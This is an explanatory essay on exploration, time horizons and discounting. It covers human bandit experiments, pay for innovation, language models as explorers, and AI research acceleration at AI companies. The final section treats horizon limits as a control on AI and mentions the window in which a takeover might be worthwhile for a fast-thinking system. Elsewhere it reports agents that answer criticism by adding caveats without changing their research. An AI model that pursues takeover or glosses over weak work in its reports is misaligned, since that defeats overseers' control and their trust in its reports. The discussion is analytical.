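Wilson and colleagues found that people explored more in long games, in two ways. In directed exploration, people choose an option because they know less about it. In random exploration, their choices become less predictable, so they sometimes try the option that looks worse by chance. To measure both, the researchers fitted a formula for the probability of choosing the less familiar machine. Leaving out any preference for the left or right side, it is:

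1 / (1 + e^(−(D + A) / (√2 × σ)))

Here D is how many more points the less familiar machine has paid on average. A is an "information bonus", the number of points a participant would give up to try that machine, and σ measures how noisy the choice is. With some made-up values, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Bonus and noise | Less familiar machine is 10 points behind | Less familiar machine is 10 points ahead |
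|---|---|---|
| No bonus, noise of 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Bonus of 5, noise of 5 | 33% | 89% |
| No bonus, noise of 10 | 33% | 67% |

When the less familiar machine is behind, a bonus and extra noise can both make people choose it more often. When it is ahead, the bonus still makes them choose it more often but noise makes them choose it less often, so researchers need both kinds of game to tell the two apart. In Feng and colleagues' data from 46 people, the bonus and the noise were both clearly higher in long games. Response times suggested that the noise rose mainly because the difference in payouts had less influence on the decision, rather than because people decided on less evidence.

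The effects can be small. In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave the task to 82 students. When the students had played both machines equally often, they chose the lower-paying one 29% of the time in short games and 36% in long ones. When they had played one machine more than the other, they chose the less familiar one 51% of the time in short games and 55% in long ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

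An ideal agent would never pick the lower-paying of two machines it knew equally well. But exploring ideally requires averaging over every possible future, which Feng and colleagues think no brain can do. A much simpler way to discover something is to vary one's choices more when more time is left.

The two kinds of exploration also seem to vary separately between people. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) cites studies that found less directed exploration in people with depression and more random exploration in people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

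### More uses or more patience?

A long game in the horizon task takes only a few seconds longer than a short one. Even at a discount rate of 30% a year, a reward loses less than a ten-millionth of its value in five seconds. The long game therefore gives people more chances to use what they learn without making them noticeably more willing to wait. The results support the prediction that exploration is worth more when more rounds remain, but we can learn little from them about discount rates.

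Sadeghiyeh and colleagues measured discounting separately with 27 questions, such as whether a student would rather have $11 today or $30 in seven days. Each student had a one in four chance of receiving real money according to one of their answers. As theory predicts, students who discounted more showed less directed exploration. Random exploration was unrelated to discounting.

Unexpectedly, the relation between discounting and directed exploration came mainly from the short games. Directed exploration is the change in a person's choices between short and long games. Impatient students were more willing to choose the less familiar machine when they had only one choice left and could not use what they learned, so their choices changed less when the game got longer. They may have liked taking risks, as the researchers had noted beforehand that impulsive people tend both to discount steeply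 and to take more risks.

### How far people are from the best rule

Earlier experiments compared people's choices with the best possible ones. Meyer and Shi (1995), in *Sequential Choice Under Ambiguity*, asked people to choose repeatedly between two imaginary airlines. Participants knew how often one airline left on time, but could learn about the other only by choosing it. They tried the unknown airline too little when it looked promising and too much when it didn't.

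Banks, Olson and Porter (1997) tested people on two two-armed bandit problems, one in which the best choice is always the option that pays more now, and another in which the best choice also depends on the value of information. On average, people behaved differently in the two problems, in the direction the theory predicts. But many people's standards for switching drifted over time, when in theory they should have stayed the same.

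Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, ran a larger test online with 215 US college students. Each student drew tickets from two or three boxes, and a winning ticket paid $0.50. The students knew that every winning rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely for each box, the same uniform prior as in the earlier examples. Some students played games of exactly 25 draws. Others played games that had a 4% chance of ending after each draw, so these also lasted 25 draws on average.

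Hudja and Woods counted a draw as an experiment if the student chose a box whose record was worse than another's. The best possible player would experiment on 3% to 6% of draws, depending on the version, while the students experimented on 18% to 30%. The students still found the best box less often. With two boxes and 25 draws, they chose it 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the best possible player.

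The students explored too much when it meant giving up expected reward and too little when it didn't. If two boxes have equally good records, trying the one with fewer draws reveals more without lowering the expected reward. But in the two-box games, students who had just used the better-known box switched to the other less than 20% of the time. Most students seemed to follow a simple rule that favoured boxes with good results and the box they had used last. A high rate of exploration therefore doesn't by itself show that someone values information.

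Students experimented less as a game went on. With two boxes and a known end, experiments made up 25% of draws in rounds 2–10 and 16% in rounds 11–25. The share fell about as much, from 26% to 17%, when students didn't know when the game would end, so much of the decline probably came from learning which box was better rather than from the approaching deadline.

People may also avoid unfamiliar options for reasons other than impatience. In *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, a doctoral thesis from the California Institute of Technology, participants valued uncertain options below their Gittins index, the value an ideal player would assign. Yet they were willing to pay too much for information about what those options were worth. An impatient person would be expected to undervalue that information too. The thesis suggests that people dislike unknown probabilities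 and take mental shortcuts.

### Paying people to find a better method

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had each participant run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. Participants chose the stand's location and the lemonade's price, colour, sugar content and lemon content, which allowed more than 6 million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district, and mentioned never having tried another location.

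The best plan was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade near the school. A participant who moved the stand there had to change at least two other settings to earn as much as before, so a first attempt was likely to lose money. Participants could therefore improve an existing method slightly or accept early losses while looking for a much better one.

Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different pay schemes:

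| Participants' pay | Ended in the best location | Periods spent away from the business district, first half | Average profit in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| Half the profit from all 20 periods | 40% | 51% | 111 |
| Half the profit from the last 10 periods | 80% | 82% | 140 |

All three groups expected to play 20 periods, so the pay schemes didn't change how long the game lasted. Participants paid only for the last ten periods lost no money by failing early, as if research cost nothing.

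Suppose the old recipe earns 100 a period. Searching for a better one earns only 40 a period for six periods and has a 50% chance of finding a recipe that earns 145. The search loses 360 in profit, then adds an average of 315 over the other 14 periods, so someone paid for profits in all 20 periods should keep the old recipe. If they are paid only for profits in the last ten, they should search, because the early losses don't affect their pay and the average gain over those periods is 225. In this example, the search would leave the stand's owner slightly worse off on average, so paying only for later profits can also encourage too much research. In the experiment itself, Ederer and Manso found that this scheme led to better performance than the other two.

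Failing also didn't reduce the pay of people on a fixed wage, but they had no financial reason to succeed. Only 55% of them kept careful notes of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on late profits. People needed a reason to care about the later result as well as freedom from short-term pressure.

Two more groups were paid for late profits, but their game would end after ten periods if their early profits were too low. Participants could avoid this by following the old manager's advice. Ederer and Manso promised one of the groups 250 francs ($2.50) if the game ended early, and 65% of that group found the best location, compared with 45% of the group without the promise. This supports Laux's argument that the threat of dismissal can undo the effect of long-term pay. The threat in this experiment differs from a fixed chance of shutdown in each round because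 exploring made an early end more likely.

Participants were randomly assigned to pay schemes, so the experiment is good evidence about the schemes' effects. But a session lasted about an hour and people earned an average of $24, so nobody had to wait years for a result or risk a career. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record planned experiments, lists an attempt to replicate the three main pay schemes with new participants.

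### Long and short research grants

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for a similar effect among working scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, tolerates early failure and waits a long time before judging scientists' results. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles, specify deliverables in advance, and are unlikely to be renewed if the project fails.

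According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 life scientists whom HHMI began to support between 1993 and 1995, tracking their work until 2006. They found that these scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than NIH-funded scientists with similar earlier achievements. The HHMI scientists also moved into new lines of research.

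This result concerns real research over a decade, but it is weaker evidence about cause than the lemonade experiment because HHMI chooses scientists it expects to do well. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled the HHMI group, then compared how each group's work changed over time. This removes differences that show up in a scientist's record and any fixed difference in ability. But if HHMI is good at spotting scientists whose best ideas are still to come, those scientists would have improved more than the others even with ordinary grants.

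HHMI scientists had more time, more freedom to change direction and less to fear from failure, so comparing the grants can't isolate the effect of a longer horizon. In the lemonade experiment, tolerance of failure made a large difference even though the length of the game stayed the same.

### Language models as explorers

Researchers have given language models many of the same tasks as people, partly because they hope to use models as substitutes for human participants. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, on the horizon task. The researchers measured how well Centaur predicted a person's next choice, and also let it make the choices itself. A model that has read a person's earlier choices can predict that the person will explore next, yet explore at the wrong times when it plays alone. The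 paper concludes that Centaur can't yet stand in for people.

In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested whether language models could help an agent with bandit problems. Some of these were contextual: the best option depends on the circumstances, as the best drug might depend on a patient's age. They tested exploiting (using past results to choose the best option now) separately from exploring (finding new options to try).

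The models did poorly at exploiting. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the most promising but were often too slow or expensive to be practical. Other models did substantially better on problems of medium difficulty when they could use tools or summarise past results. Even so, every model did worse than a simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data, even when the real relationship wasn't a straight line.

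The models were more useful for exploring when there were many possible options with meaningful descriptions, from which they could suggest good candidates to try. An ordinary bandit algorithm treats its options as unlabelled, so it can't use what is already known about them. Researchers can often use that knowledge to decide which of thousands of materials or designs to test first. Harris and Slivkins's results therefore favour using a language model to suggest what to try and a statistical method to keep track of what works.

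These results date from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. They are better evidence of which parts of exploration were hard for language models at the time than of what the best models can do now.

### Discoveries that lead to other discoveries

An invention can make further inventions possible, whereas trying one machine in a bandit problem never creates another. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used a game in which one discovery can lead to others. Players start with a few elements and combine them to make as many new ones as possible. In a game of this kind, a player might combine clay and fire to make a brick, then use the brick to make a wall.

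A good player needs to consider which elements will be useful later. An element that combines with 20 others is worth more than one that combines with none, even though each adds one to the score. The study calls this strategy "empowerment". It compared how people and language models used empowerment and a second strategy, trying combinations because their results are uncertain.

Even this game leaves out the main choice in a research investment. Discovering elements is the goal, so a player never has to give up output to explore. A closer test would be a simulated factory or business in which spending on technology reduces early production. Researchers could then vary the game's length and see whether the agent changes its plan.

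Designing the brick press is worthwhile when an agent has 100 days but not when it has 40, so researchers could use it to test whether an agent takes its time horizon into account. They would have to run both versions, because an agent may build the press every time just because it likes building things, or never build it because it hasn't noticed that it could.

If an agent makes bricks by hand instead of building the press, even with 100 days, it may be impatient or it may have planned badly. Researchers could show it that the press would produce more bricks in that time. If it then builds the press, it had planned badly. If it still refuses, they could offer it 10 bricks today or 15 in 20 days, with no research involved, to test whether it minds the delay itself.

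The AI agents in *CEO-Bench* lost money even in the short version of their simulated business, so researchers would need to run checks of this kind before concluding that the agents are impatient.

Researchers should also vary whether they tell the agent when the game will end. Participants in the horizon task know how many choices they have left, but a company doesn't know when a rival will overtake it, and an AI agent may not know when someone will shut it down. An agent could respond well to a stated deadline and still invest too much or too little when it has to estimate the deadline itself.

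## Fast-thinking AI: research time measured by the thinker and by the calendar

An agent can measure the time left before its deadline by the calendar or by how much thinking it does (subjective time). For people the two are much the same. An AI system that thought 1,000 times faster than a person would do 1,000 years' worth of human thinking in one calendar year. Thinking faster shortens the research lag, but it can also change how heavily the agent discounts the result.

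### Two ways to discount

Suppose an agent thinks k times faster than a person and discounts at a rate of r per year of its own thinking. Each calendar year contains k years of thinking, so its calendar discount rate is kr. If k is 1,000 and r is 5%, the agent gives a gain one calendar year away e^(−50), or about 2 × 10^(−22), of its full weight, and each five calendar days of delay halve the gain's value. An equally fast agent that discounts at 5% per calendar year gives the same gain 95% of its full weight.

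The project that costs 100 and saves 20 a year once finished takes a person five years. If the research is all thinking, the fast agent finishes it in about 44 hours.

| Agent | What the research saves | Value of the savings today |
|---|---|---|
| Person, discounting at 5% | 20 per calendar year | 311 |
| Fast agent, discounting by the calendar | 20 per calendar year | 400 |
| Fast agent, discounting by its own thinking | 20 per calendar year | 0.3 |
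| Fast agent, discounting by its own thinking | 20 per year of thinking | 311 |

The agent in the third row should turn the project down, because the savings arrive extremely slowly when measured in its own thinking time. The agent in the last row gets savings as fast as it thinks, for example because the invention is an algorithm it uses all the time. A fast agent that discounts by its own thinking time may therefore improve its algorithms and ignore better ways to make steel.

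Such an agent could also switch itself off while it waits, so a year on the calendar would add no subjective time. It would have to trust that nobody would delete it or take its savings in the meantime.

The discount factors used in reinforcement learning apply per step, so they work like subjective discounting. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 69 steps away has about half the weight of an immediate one. That is 69 seconds for a system that takes one step a second, and about 7 seconds if faster hardware lets it take ten. If the trained system itself discounts this way, running it faster makes it more impatient in calendar time.

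### Minds a thousand or a million times faster

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy run by software copies of human brains. He assumed that a typical copy would think about 1,000 times faster than a person and that the economy would double every month or so. Such a copy would experience a month as about 83 years, so the economy would grow by less than 1% per subjective year. If the copy discounted future returns at 5% per subjective year, it should refuse an investment that doubles its money in a month, because the doubled sum would be worth only about 3% of the original investment at the time it invested.

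Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described a mind that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The physical world would seem slow to such a mind, and a one-minute chemical reaction would seem to last nearly two years. Bostrom therefore expected it to prefer working with digital objects.

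Current AI systems are much slower than this. In an example from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's language model Claude took about two hours to find the cause of a software fault, which would normally have taken two to three days.

### Thinking and waiting

If a project needs M years of human thinking and W years of waiting for the world, an agent that thinks k times faster finishes it in:

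W + M/k

If a ten-year project is half thinking and half physical work that nobody can hurry, an agent that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes it in five years and two days, and even faster thinking can't bring that below five years. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

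The agent may be able to shorten the wait by running experiments at the same time. Suppose the five years consist of 20 experiments that take three months each. If none depends on the result of another, the agent can run them all at once and finish the project in just over three months. If they have to come in four rounds, each planned from the results of the last, it needs a year.

Running experiments at the same time can be wasteful. Suppose an agent has 20 experiments it could run, each with a 10% chance of success, and needs only one success. If it runs them one at a time and stops at the first success, it will run about nine on average. Running all 20 together saves time but more than doubles the number of experiments.

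More thinking can also reduce the number of experiments an agent needs. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed molecules that attach to chosen proteins, an early step in making a drug. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded for 14 of 15 proteins and that 22% to 35% of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Each success therefore takes about three to five tests on average instead of seven to ten. A laboratory that tests many designs at once may save more money than time.

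Other waits are harder to avoid. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Researchers could find out sooner if they had a reliable surrogate endpoint, like those in the blood cancer trials.

### Would computing hold back AI research?

AI research happens mostly on computers, so it involves little waiting for crops or patients. But researchers test ideas by training models on a limited number of shared chips. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought argue that AI systems able to replace human researchers could speed up software progress even without more chips. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are more doubtful, because extra researchers help little if they have to queue for the same computers. Davidson replies that better researchers can learn more from the same chips, for example by designing smaller experiments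 and stopping bad ones early.

Economists can express the disagreement in one formula. Let L be the amount of thinking and E the amount of computing for experiments, both starting at 1. If the two matter equally at the start, the speed of research is:

(½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how well thinking can replace experiments. The table shows what happens if thinking increases 1,000-fold while computing stays the same.

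| ρ | Speed of research | Limit, however much thinking there is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 266 times faster | None |
| Close to 0 | 32 times faster | None |
| −0.25 | 8 times faster | 16 times |
| −1 | 2 times faster | 2 times |

The last row repeats the ten-year project, with computing in place of physical work. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips to try to estimate how replaceable computing is, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings as inconclusive.

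The supply of computing power could also limit the use of new ideas. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past improvements in algorithms mostly helped very large training runs. If that continues, AI researchers might invent better algorithms and then have to wait for enough chips to benefit from them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a little evidence that chips are scarce. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on the company's most advanced model, and the computing its researchers used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. In the same week, they increased their work on other models, making up about 85% of the fall. They apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects computing to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

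### How strong the feedback has to be

If AI systems improve AI research, each generation helps to build the next. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training computing. They multiplied the strengths of three links:

(return to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

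The first link is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The third link is estimated at about 6.5, with capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A 1% improvement in algorithms therefore adds about 0.065 points to the index. The second link has to be larger than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

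The best available estimate for the second link is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three links about 0.56. For the product to reach the threshold, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

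Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, but that the gain per point was probably rising. Reaching 1 wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration. If a program already runs at half the speed its hardware allows, AI can at most double its speed.

How quickly research speeds up also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. If every round makes research 50% faster, four three-month rounds make it about five times faster in a year, while a single year-long round makes it 1.5 times faster. Faster thinking shortens the time it takes to design the next model, but researchers still have to wait for the model to train.

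### What AI companies report about themselves

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies. The companies' own figures suggest that this use has grown quickly since.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without AI.

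Claude does best when people give it a clear measure of success. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the suggestion from one model, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, that copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. People at the company are still better at judging which problems matter and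 recognising dead ends.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. This figure measures how long the agents ran, so it doesn't show how much useful research they did. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene. People set the priorities, and high-level planning was a very small part of what the agents wrote.

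### An outside test of open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading AI conference.

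The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

The two agents also used their time badly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both had spent less than half of their model budgets by the end. Fast thinking didn't help them much, because they stopped looking for better ideas long before they had to.

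A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the results. It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on this kind of open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

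In May 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, criticised the sample size and wording of an earlier Anthropic survey about AI research, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall estimate was a rough doubling in the pace of progress (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning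 for that figure from the public version.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe AI had doubled the company's rate of progress. In a November filing for its share offering, it said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

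Doubling the pace of overall AI progress takes more than doubling the speed of research, because AI assistance doesn't directly provide more chips or data (Linch, 2026, *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*). Suppose training computing grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in line with estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. If computing growth stays the same, algorithms have to improve about 40-fold a year for overall progress to double, which is about 3.4 times their earlier rate on a logarithmic scale.

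Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Even if they were right, we shouldn't expect research to go 12 times faster, because thinking 12 times faster saves less than half the time in the ten-year project that is half waiting. The employees may also have exaggerated, a possibility METR had warned about in May.

The figure of 12 was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If their answers are accurate and measure research effort, the doubling exceeds the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher on the index. So the feedback may have become much stronger since Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate, but employees' answers are weak evidence for such an important number.

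METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further. This is evidence against the view that computing power already severely limits research. It doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, because Anthropic's computing power grew throughout the period.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the findings to mean that AI could be less than a year from improving itself without people if the trend continues. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. One year of faster progress at one company isn't enough to show that the acceleration will sustain itself.

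### What fast research does to a short horizon

Suppose the brickmaker is an AI system with a ten-day horizon. At human speed, designing the press takes 20 days, so the system should make 100 bricks by hand. If it thinks ten times faster, it can design the press in two days and make 120 bricks in the other eight. The press is worthwhile if the system thinks more than six times faster than a human.

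But suppose the metal parts take five of the 20 days to cool. However fast the system thinks, it can't use the press before day five and would finish with at most 75 bricks, so it should make bricks by hand instead.

Developers who give a system a short horizon so that it won't pursue new technology may therefore have to shorten the horizon as the system gets faster. At 1,000 times human speed, a system does 27 years of thinking in ten days. To limit it to ten days of thinking, developers would have to set a horizon of about 14 minutes. Even under the LessWrong proposal for a one-second half-life, the system would do 28 hours of thinking in the 100 seconds in which a takeover might still be worthwhile.

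Doubling research speed would shorten a one-year project to six months, which is still far too long for an agent with a ten-day horizon. Shortening it to a week would take a 52-fold speed-up, and would be impossible if the project involved more than a week of waiting. If the agent could finish in a week, it would have three days left to use the result, so research that cost 100 would be worthwhile if it saved more than about 33 a day.
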